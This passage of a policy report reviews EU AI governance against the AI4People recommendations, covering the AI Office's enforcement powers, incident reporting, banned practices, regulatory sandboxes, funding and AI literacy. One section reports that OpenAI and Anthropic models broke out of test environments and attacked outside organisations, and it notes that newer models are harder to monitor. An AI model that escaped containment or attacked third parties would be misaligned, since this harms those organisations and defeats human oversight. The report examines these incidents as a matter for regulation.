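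| Monitoring after release | Companies, doctors and patients report suspected side effects | Developers of the most powerful models report serious incidents |
| Withdrawal | Recommends it; the Commission decides | Can require it, using the Commission's powers |

The AI Office arguably has the stronger withdrawal powers of the two. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose AI models by demanding documents, evaluating models and requiring companies to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

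The Digital Omnibus extended the AI Office's remit beyond models to most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or one from the same corporate group, and to AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. The Office can inspect premises, make a company's promises legally binding and recall a system. If a national authority asks it to act, it must say within four months whether it will.

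The largest difference is approval before sale. A medicine that needs EU approval cannot be sold until its evaluation is finished, which can take 210 days, excluding the time the company spends answering questions. A developer of general-purpose models can release a model without prior approval if it has met its duties to test the model and reduce the risks. However, the Omnibus makes the Commission responsible for checking systems in its remit that need an outside assessment before sale. This group is likely to be small because, among the listed uses, only biometric systems can need one.

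The medicines procedure seems unlikely to work unchanged for AI models. Gray Swan lists three new Gemini models between 10 and 18 November 2026, and a 210-day review of the first would have lasted well into 2027. A regulator could require approval only for models with the largest jumps in capability, or approve a company's testing methods, but the committee did not discuss these alternatives.

The staffing gap is harder to excuse. Days before the new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 people. Eight think tanks and dozens of experts have asked the Commission to raise that number to 160 by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech news site. The medicines agency needs more people because it has far more products to examine. But the evaluation unit must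 keep up with companies that employ thousands, and the European Union wrote into the Omnibus that the Office should have enough permanent staff with technical expertise.

### The first test of the new powers

The Office's first major case began before its powers took effect. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

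The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October and later asked for more. According to Uuk, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

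The two companies may have a good legal defence, because the AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The defence would be weaker for a model that the company was already selling at the time.

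Neither point 9 nor the AI Act clearly covers harm that an AI model does to outsiders before it goes on sale. This is where the medicines model would have been most useful. Companies need permission from national authorities to test a new drug on people in the EU, because the test itself can hurt someone. The committee borrowed the medicines agency's evaluation of products and its monitoring after release, but did not mention any control over trials.

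### Reporting incidents

The committee again used medicines as its example for monitoring after release. Some organisations would have to report problems, and other users would have an easy way to do so.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse information on how their systems perform in use. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents to the national authority. Such incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider learns of the incident, but it is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

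Both articles have formally applied since August 2026. However, like the right to an explanation, they depend on the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which have been postponed to December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission has until September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plans.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The voluntary code of practice that explains this duty gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

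Ordinary users still have no easy way to report problems with AI systems. With medicines, a patient can report a suspected side effect directly, and the report enters a shared European database where specialists look for patterns. The AI Act's complaint procedure covers only suspected breaches of the law. If a hundred people each saw a slightly odd result that no one would call illegal, nobody would combine their experiences to look for a pattern.

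### Inside or outside the Commission

The most detailed case for a separate agency came from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI. Its November 2020 briefing, *A European Agency for AI*, called for a body with guaranteed funding. The agency would identify uses of AI that should be off limits, run a risk alert system, set criteria for conformity assessments and coordinate national authorities. Bernd Stahl, who led the project, and three colleagues argued for an agency again in a 2022 journal article, saying its purpose should be to protect fundamental rights and ethical values.

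The SHERPA agency would have been independent but fairly weak. Its listed tasks don't include approving products or fining companies, and the evaluation and supervision in point 9 both go further than those tasks. The briefing doesn't cite the AI4People paper, so it provides no evidence that the paper influenced the proposal.

There are good arguments for keeping the work inside the Commission. Creating an agency requires a founding law and a management board, and member states usually compete to host it. The Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act against many of the same companies. EU case law also limits how much discretion an agency can exercise, which is one reason the Commission, not the European Medicines Agency, formally authorises medicines. An independent AI agency might have done the scientific work but left the difficult decisions to the Commission.

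The main objection is that the Commission has other interests. Its AI Office promotes European AI as well as policing it. The Commission is also seeking a global AI agreement that would include the United States, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk, while it decides whether to investigate two American companies. It may handle the case fairly, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether a delay is for legal or diplomatic reasons.

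Independent scientists would help with this even if the Commission kept the final decision, because it would find a published evaluation awkward to ignore. Campaigners made a similar request in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. They pointed out that the most demanding duties for general-purpose models rest on what developers declare about themselves, and urged the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. They did not ask for a new agency, and better verification would probably do more for safety than a change of legal status.

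### The observatory

Under Point 10, a European observatory would watch developments, host debate, keep a repository of AI literature and software, and issue step-by-step guidance. Several bodies have taken on some of these tasks.

| Observatory | Watching | Debate | Repository | Guidance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Watch (European Commission, 2018) | Yes | Little | Its own reports and data | Little | Apparently inactive; most reports date from 2020 to 2022 |
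| Observatory on Society and AI (AI4EU project, 2019) | Yes, on social and ethical effects | Yes | Articles; the wider project stored software | Some | The project has ended |
| OECD.AI Policy Observatory (2020) | Yes | Yes, through expert groups | Policies, incidents and tools | Mainly for governments | Running |
| AI observatory in the Apply AI Strategy (2025) | Planned | Left to a separate forum | Not announced | Not announced | Announced in October 2025 |

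AI4EU, a three-year, EU-funded project to build a shared platform for European AI research, came closest to the full design. Its observatory, run from Ca' Foscari University in Venice, published articles and organised working groups on ethical, legal and social questions. The software platform continued under later projects, but the observatory does not seem to have continued as a separate body. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the most complete service today, which is useful to Europeans although the OECD is not a European institution.

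The Commission announced its newest observatory in a strategy to get businesses and public services to use more AI. The observatory's job is to follow trends and measure AI's effects in particular industries. That job is narrower than the one in point 10, and it relates more to the committee's worry about underuse.

The AI Office and its advisory bodies do much of the remaining work. The Office publishes guidelines on the Act. At a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026, it presented a review of recent AI capabilities and incidents, and members discussed AI companions or AI agents as a possible subject for future advice. All four tasks are therefore being done, but no single public place covers them all.

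The paper probably had little influence on these developments. The Commission launched AI Watch in December 2018, and AI4EU began work the following month. Both must have been in preparation before the committee published its recommendation on 26 November.

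## Limits on delegation, public funding, test zones, professional codes and ethics training

In point 2, the committee asked which tasks and decisions people should not hand over to AI. It wanted the public to help decide, and in point 17 it proposed funding the opinion research and consultations needed. The EU has since set some limits, with little public input.

### Red lines

The High-Level Expert Group asked Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should rule out. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* (April 2019) that the two men held several workshops and proposed limits on autonomous weapons research, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by facial recognition, and AI systems that conceal that they are AI.

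Metzinger says the group's chair, the former Nokia executive Pekka Ala-Pietilä, then told him to remove every reference to "non-negotiable" uses. Metzinger told EUobserver that industry members had given an ultimatum: "this word will not be in the document, or we are leaving." The final guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. Ursula Pachl, who represented European consumer organisations in the group, also blamed industry, particularly the director of DigitalEurope, who declined to comment. Metzinger and Pachl both wanted stricter rules, so neither is a neutral witness, but the terms they say industry objected to are missing from the final text.

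Another cut was to a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems becoming independent of people, which Metzinger and others had drafted. Klöver and Fanta report that Floridi and Dignum, who both co-wrote the AI4People paper, threatened to withdraw if the section stayed, and that it was reduced to a footnote, which also recorded that many members found such risks unrealistic. The subject has since become less remote. Uuk reports that the AI Office's November 2026 review of AI capabilities and incidents also covered the automation of AI research.

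The idea of bans returned quickly. In its June 2019 recommendations to governments, the expert group called for a ban on scoring individuals on a mass scale. The Commission proposed four bans in April 2021, and Parliament and the member states extended the list during the negotiations. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now counts nine prohibited practices:

- harmful manipulation and deception
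- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting whether an individual will commit a crime
- scraping facial images from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time biometric identification by police in public places
- generating intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material

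The first eight bans have applied since February 2025 and the last since 2 December 2026. Several have exceptions. Only one of Metzinger's four red lines, the one on citizen scoring, became a fairly general ban. The police may still use live facial recognition for some purposes, such as searching for a missing person. Companies may offer chatbots that sound human if they tell users that they are talking to a machine. The Act does not cover military systems.

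The newest ban shows that even an uncontroversial limit needs detailed drafting. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company may not sell a system intended to produce such images. It also may not sell a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them with it and the company has not taken reasonable precautions. Users break the rule only if they use a system to produce such images.

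Most of the nine bans do not really address the committee's question, because they prohibit harmful uses of AI rather than the delegation of decisions. Manipulation, for example, is wrong whether a person or a machine does it. The ban on crime prediction comes closer, because it stops the police from relying solely on profiling to predict that someone will offend but lets them use AI to support a human assessment based on facts. For high-risk systems, the Act requires human oversight but does not prohibit automating the decision.

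The 2024 Platform Work Directive contains the clearest example of the kind of rule point 2 describes. It requires a human being to take any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. The directive covers only one part of the labour market, people who find work through apps such as Uber.

### Who was asked

The public had a small part in this. The Commission's 2020 consultation on its White Paper was open to anyone and drew 1,215 responses, 406 of them from private individuals. The questionnaire asked about biometric identification in public places, and more than a quarter of respondents wanted a general ban on it there. But the White Paper proposed no list of bans, so respondents had few other possible bans to comment on. A later European citizens' initiative against biometric mass surveillance fell far short of the million signatures it needed.

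People also choose whether to answer consultations, so those who do may not think like everyone else. Random selection avoids much of this problem. In 2023 the Commission brought together about 150 randomly selected people from across the EU to discuss virtual worlds, but it did not hold a similar panel on what AI should never do. Belgium convened 60 randomly selected residents to discuss AI in 2024, after negotiators had agreed on the bans.

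Opinion research has made more progress. The EU's Eurobarometer surveys have asked about AI several times, and in one published in February 2025, 84 per cent of respondents said that AI at work needed careful management. That result is too general to settle whether, for example, a machine should be allowed to reject a job application. Floridi and colleagues had suggested also presenting people with simulated ethical dilemmas, and wanted the research to lead to jointly written policy.

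The Act's Advisory Forum provides the continuing dialogue between interested parties that point 2 also mentions. In November 2026 it elected two co-chairs, one from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, a civil liberties group, and one from the Portuguese AI company Starkdata. But its members represent organisations rather than the general public. The Commission has to review the list of bans every year, which gives it regular opportunities to consult the public.

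### What the money is for

In points 12 to 15, the committee asked the EU to use funding to reward AI that was "socially preferable (not merely acceptable)" and good for the environment, and to finance a long-term research effort aimed at social good. It also wanted funding for interdisciplinary work and for work on ethical, legal and social questions within AI projects.

The EU has spent more on AI. The Commission's April 2018 strategy, published seven months before the paper, raised research funding to €1.5 billion for 2018 to 2020. For 2021 onwards, it set a target of €1 billion a year through Horizon Europe, which funds research, and Digital Europe, which funds putting technology to use. In February 2025 the Commission announced InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. That total includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large computing centres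 for training AI models.

This funding is only loosely tied to the aims in the paper. Point 15 has most plausibly been adopted, because applicants to Horizon Europe must complete an ethics self-assessment that includes questions on AI, and reviewers can demand changes. However, this check only establishes whether a project is acceptable. If one team proposes software for targeting advertisements and another proposes software for detecting pneumonia in rural clinics, both may pass, and passing gives the second team no advantage. The second project's social value counts towards its score only if that kind of benefit is part of the call for proposals.

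The committee also recommended prize competitions like those of DARPA, the American defence research agency that held races for self-driving cars. The Commission ran one in 2024, the Large AI Grand Challenge. Four companies shared €1 million and eight million hours of supercomputer time to build large language models. The format matches point 12, but the main aim was to help European companies catch up with the American ones that dominate the technology.

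Point 14 has received some funding. In 2020 the Commission put about €50 million into networks of AI research centres, one of which, HumanE-AI-Net, brought computer scientists together with social scientists. That is a small sum compared with €20 billion for computing centres. The committee had hoped that public research would be a "unique counterbalance" to commercial trends, but much of the new money instead helps Europe follow them.

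### Test zones

In point 16, the committee proposed "lawfully de-regulated special zones" for testing AI, modelled on Germany's test highways and Japan's *Tokku*, special zones with relaxed rules. Researchers have been able to test robots on public streets in the *Tokku* around Fukuoka since 2003.

The AI Act's version is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which a company develops and tests a system before selling it. It works in four steps:

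1. The company applies with a new system that is not yet on the market.
2. The company and a national authority agree on a plan covering the aims, timetable, methods and safeguards.
3. The company develops and tests the system, in some cases with real users. The authority gives guidance and can stop the tests if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.
4. The authority writes a report, which the company can use as evidence that it complies with the Act.

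Small firms can join the European Union's AI regulatory sandboxes free of charge. Under Article 57 of the AI Act, a company that follows the sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith faces no administrative fines, but it remains liable for any damage its tests do to other people.

A sandbox therefore offers advice about the law more than exemption from it. Its protection from fines adds little under the AI Act, because most duties begin when a product goes on sale and a company still testing its system has few to break. The protection matters more under other laws, such as data protection law, where the relevant authority has taken part in the sandbox. Participants may also reuse personal data for some projects in the public interest.

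Two changes in 2026 come closer to what the committee proposed. The Omnibus lets member states set up frameworks for testing AI in products such as cars and aircraft under real conditions, and directs authorities to remove practical obstacles to using public infrastructure. That could support something much like a test highway. On 4 December, member states also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, which can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026). The principles are not binding, as Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) noted when the Commission proposed them.

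Each EU member state was supposed to have a sandbox running by 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that only one of the 27 had an operational sandbox when negotiators agreed on the delay in May 2026. That was Spain, which began with 12 high-risk systems in 2025 and used what it learned to publish guidance for other companies. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026) cites an August 2025 count in which five more countries were setting one up, four intended to, and 16 had not announced any plans. Counts differ, partly because some countries, including Denmark, started AI sandboxes under data protection law.

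The evidence that sandboxes work comes mostly from finance. Companies that completed testing in the British financial regulator's sandbox attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, and the regulator authorised products about 40 per cent faster, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025). The regulator chose which companies to admit, so some of them would probably have done well anyway, but a study that compared them with similar companies still found an increase in capital. However, investment does not measure safety, and faster authorisation is of little use to most AI companies, which do not need authorisation. Marcelin also warns that companies may look for the most lenient sandbox, since each country runs its own.

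The Commission and member states are separately providing the kind of financial support the committee called for. They are giving over €220 million over five years to four EU testing facilities, one each for farming, health care, manufacturing and cities. Britain had started its financial sandbox in 2016, so the EU could have got the idea without the AI4People paper.

### Workers

In Point 11, the committee called for legal instruments and contract templates for people who work alongside machines. It added that an AI Adjustment Fund, modelled on the European Globalisation Adjustment Fund, could help workers move into new jobs. The European fund pays for retraining and job-search help after mass redundancies.

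The EU widened the existing fund instead of creating a new one. Since 2021 it has covered large restructurings whatever their cause, including automation. The threshold also fell from 500 redundancies to 200, normally within four months at one company. This is partial uptake, but the design suits factory closures better than gradual job losses from AI. If a translation company employs 300 people and does not replace the 40 who leave each year, it will lose 200 jobs in five years without making anyone redundant, so the fund will not pay. The fund is also small. In 2024 the EU cut its annual ceiling from €186 million to €30 million, in 2018 prices. At €3,000 a person, that would help 10,000 people a year across the EU.

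The Platform Work Directive comes closest to the legal instruments in point 11. It requires a human decision before a platform closes a worker's account, entitles workers to explanations of important automated decisions, and bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional state. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Office workers whose managers use similar software do not have the same protection, although the AI Act will require employers to inform staff before using high-risk systems at work. The EU has not produced the contract templates that point 11 also calls for.

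### Professional codes and company boards

In point 18, the committee supported codes of conduct for people who work with data and AI, with specific duties like those of doctors and lawyers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large international society for computing professionals, already had such a code and revised it in 2018, a few months before the paper appeared.

Computing lacks the enforcement that backs a medical code. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise, but a programmer expelled from a professional society can keep working, because no general EU rule requires AI developers to belong to one or hold a licence. The AI Act also encourages voluntary codes, but these are for companies and other organisations, so they do not oblige an individual engineer to refuse an unethical instruction.

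The committee suggested that professional codes might limit techniques for manipulating people's attention. The EU banned the worst cases by law, and harmful manipulation is now first on the Commission's list of banned practices.

Point 19 would help company boards take responsibility for the ethics of their AI through training, an ethics committee with internal auditing powers, and perhaps a compulsory review board to examine projects before and after launch. No EU law requires such a review board, but some companies have created one voluntarily, including IBM, where Rossi has co-chaired it.

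The best-known failure is the Google advisory council that Floridi joined in 2019. Thousands of employees and others objected to one of its eight members, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The episode is weak evidence on whether point 19 would work, because Google cancelled the council before it met and its members would only have given advice.

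Axon, the American maker of Taser stun guns, provides a better test. Its ethics board had been operating for several years when, in 2022, most members advised against a trial of Taser-equipped drones. The company announced plans for such drones anyway, and nine members resigned. Axon then paused the project. The board had some influence, but only through its members' public resignations. An internal committee with the auditing powers in point 19 would also have needed the power to stop a project.

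### Does self-regulation keep the law away?

Metzinger's main complaint about the guidelines was that companies use ethics to avoid regulation, which he called "ethics washing". He argued that prolonging the debate about voluntary principles lets companies continue longer without binding rules. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2019), who had worked with him on text that the group rejected, agreed. In *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*, Parviainen extends the complaint to universities, describing a market in which technology companies buy ethics from their ethics labs.

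Floridi and colleagues presented self-regulation as a supplement to law, not a substitute for it. They held that obeying the law is necessary but far from sufficient, and compared this to the difference between playing a game by the rules and playing it well. Their list includes an oversight agency and compulsory insurance alongside professional codes. This answers the charge that they wanted ethics in place of law, but Metzinger's objection is mainly about time, since a committee that sincerely wants both can still spend a year on the part that companies prefer.

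The expert group's work offers some evidence for his view. Klöver and Fanta report that the group suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared the ethics guidelines would be late. But the interruption lasted only months, and the Commission proposed the AI Act two years after the guidelines, using much of their vocabulary. Metzinger had expected more from politicians than from the group. In his 2019 op-ed, excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he wrote that realistically only the next Commission could draw convincing red lines. That Commission later proposed the first four bans. In *Ethics washing made in Europe*, Metzinger also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but the best text in the world on the subject.

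There is more reason to worry about delay where no law followed. Professional duties and company ethics boards are still voluntary eight years after the committee recommended supporting them.

### Education and AI literacy

Point 20 has five parts, and they have developed very unevenly.

| Part of point 20 | What exists |
|---|---|
| Computer science as a basic school subject | A 2023 EU recommendation to improve computing lessons; national governments decide on curricula |
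| Ethics training for employees of AI businesses | A duty to support AI literacy, which need not include ethics |
| A European recommendation on ethics and human rights in computing degrees | No dedicated recommendation |
| Programmes for the public, officials, politicians and journalists | Free courses such as Finland's *Elements of AI*, which began before the paper |
| Links with wider initiatives | The UN's annual AI for Good summit, which also began before the paper |

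The second part has the most legal force. From February 2025, Article 4 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) required companies and public bodies that develop or use AI to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff. It did not specify a course, a test or a number of hours, and many organisations were unsure what "sufficient" meant.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed removing this duty from companies and asking the Commission and member states to encourage literacy instead. Parliament and the Council kept the duty but weakened it. Since 27 July 2026, organisations have had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The legislators said the old duty burdened small firms in particular. Stricter rules will apply to high-risk systems from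 December 2027, when organisations will have to assign oversight of them to people with the necessary competence and training.

Under the old wording, a small accountancy firm whose staff used a chatbot had to consider whether they understood it well enough to avoid mistakes. If the firm offers them a suitable course, it now has a good argument that it has complied with the new wording, even if some employees learn very little.

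Literacy is also a narrower aim than the committee's. A nurse with good AI literacy knows that a diagnostic system can miss rare diseases and checks its results. Ethics training would help the nurse or the hospital's managers consider whether the system should decide who gets a bed. The Act's definition of literacy includes awareness of the harm AI can do, so a good course may cover both. But an employer can comply by teaching people to use the software safely.

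University degrees matter more for the people who build these systems. In 2022, Ioannis Stavrakakis and colleagues published a survey of 61 universities in 23 European countries. A sizeable minority did not teach computer ethics to their computing students. The true share may be higher, since lecturers who care about the subject were probably more likely to reply. A university counted as teaching ethics may offer anything from a single lecture to a whole course. The survey predates the spread of chatbots. A computing student in Europe can therefore still graduate without studying the questions the committee wanted every AI developer to consider.
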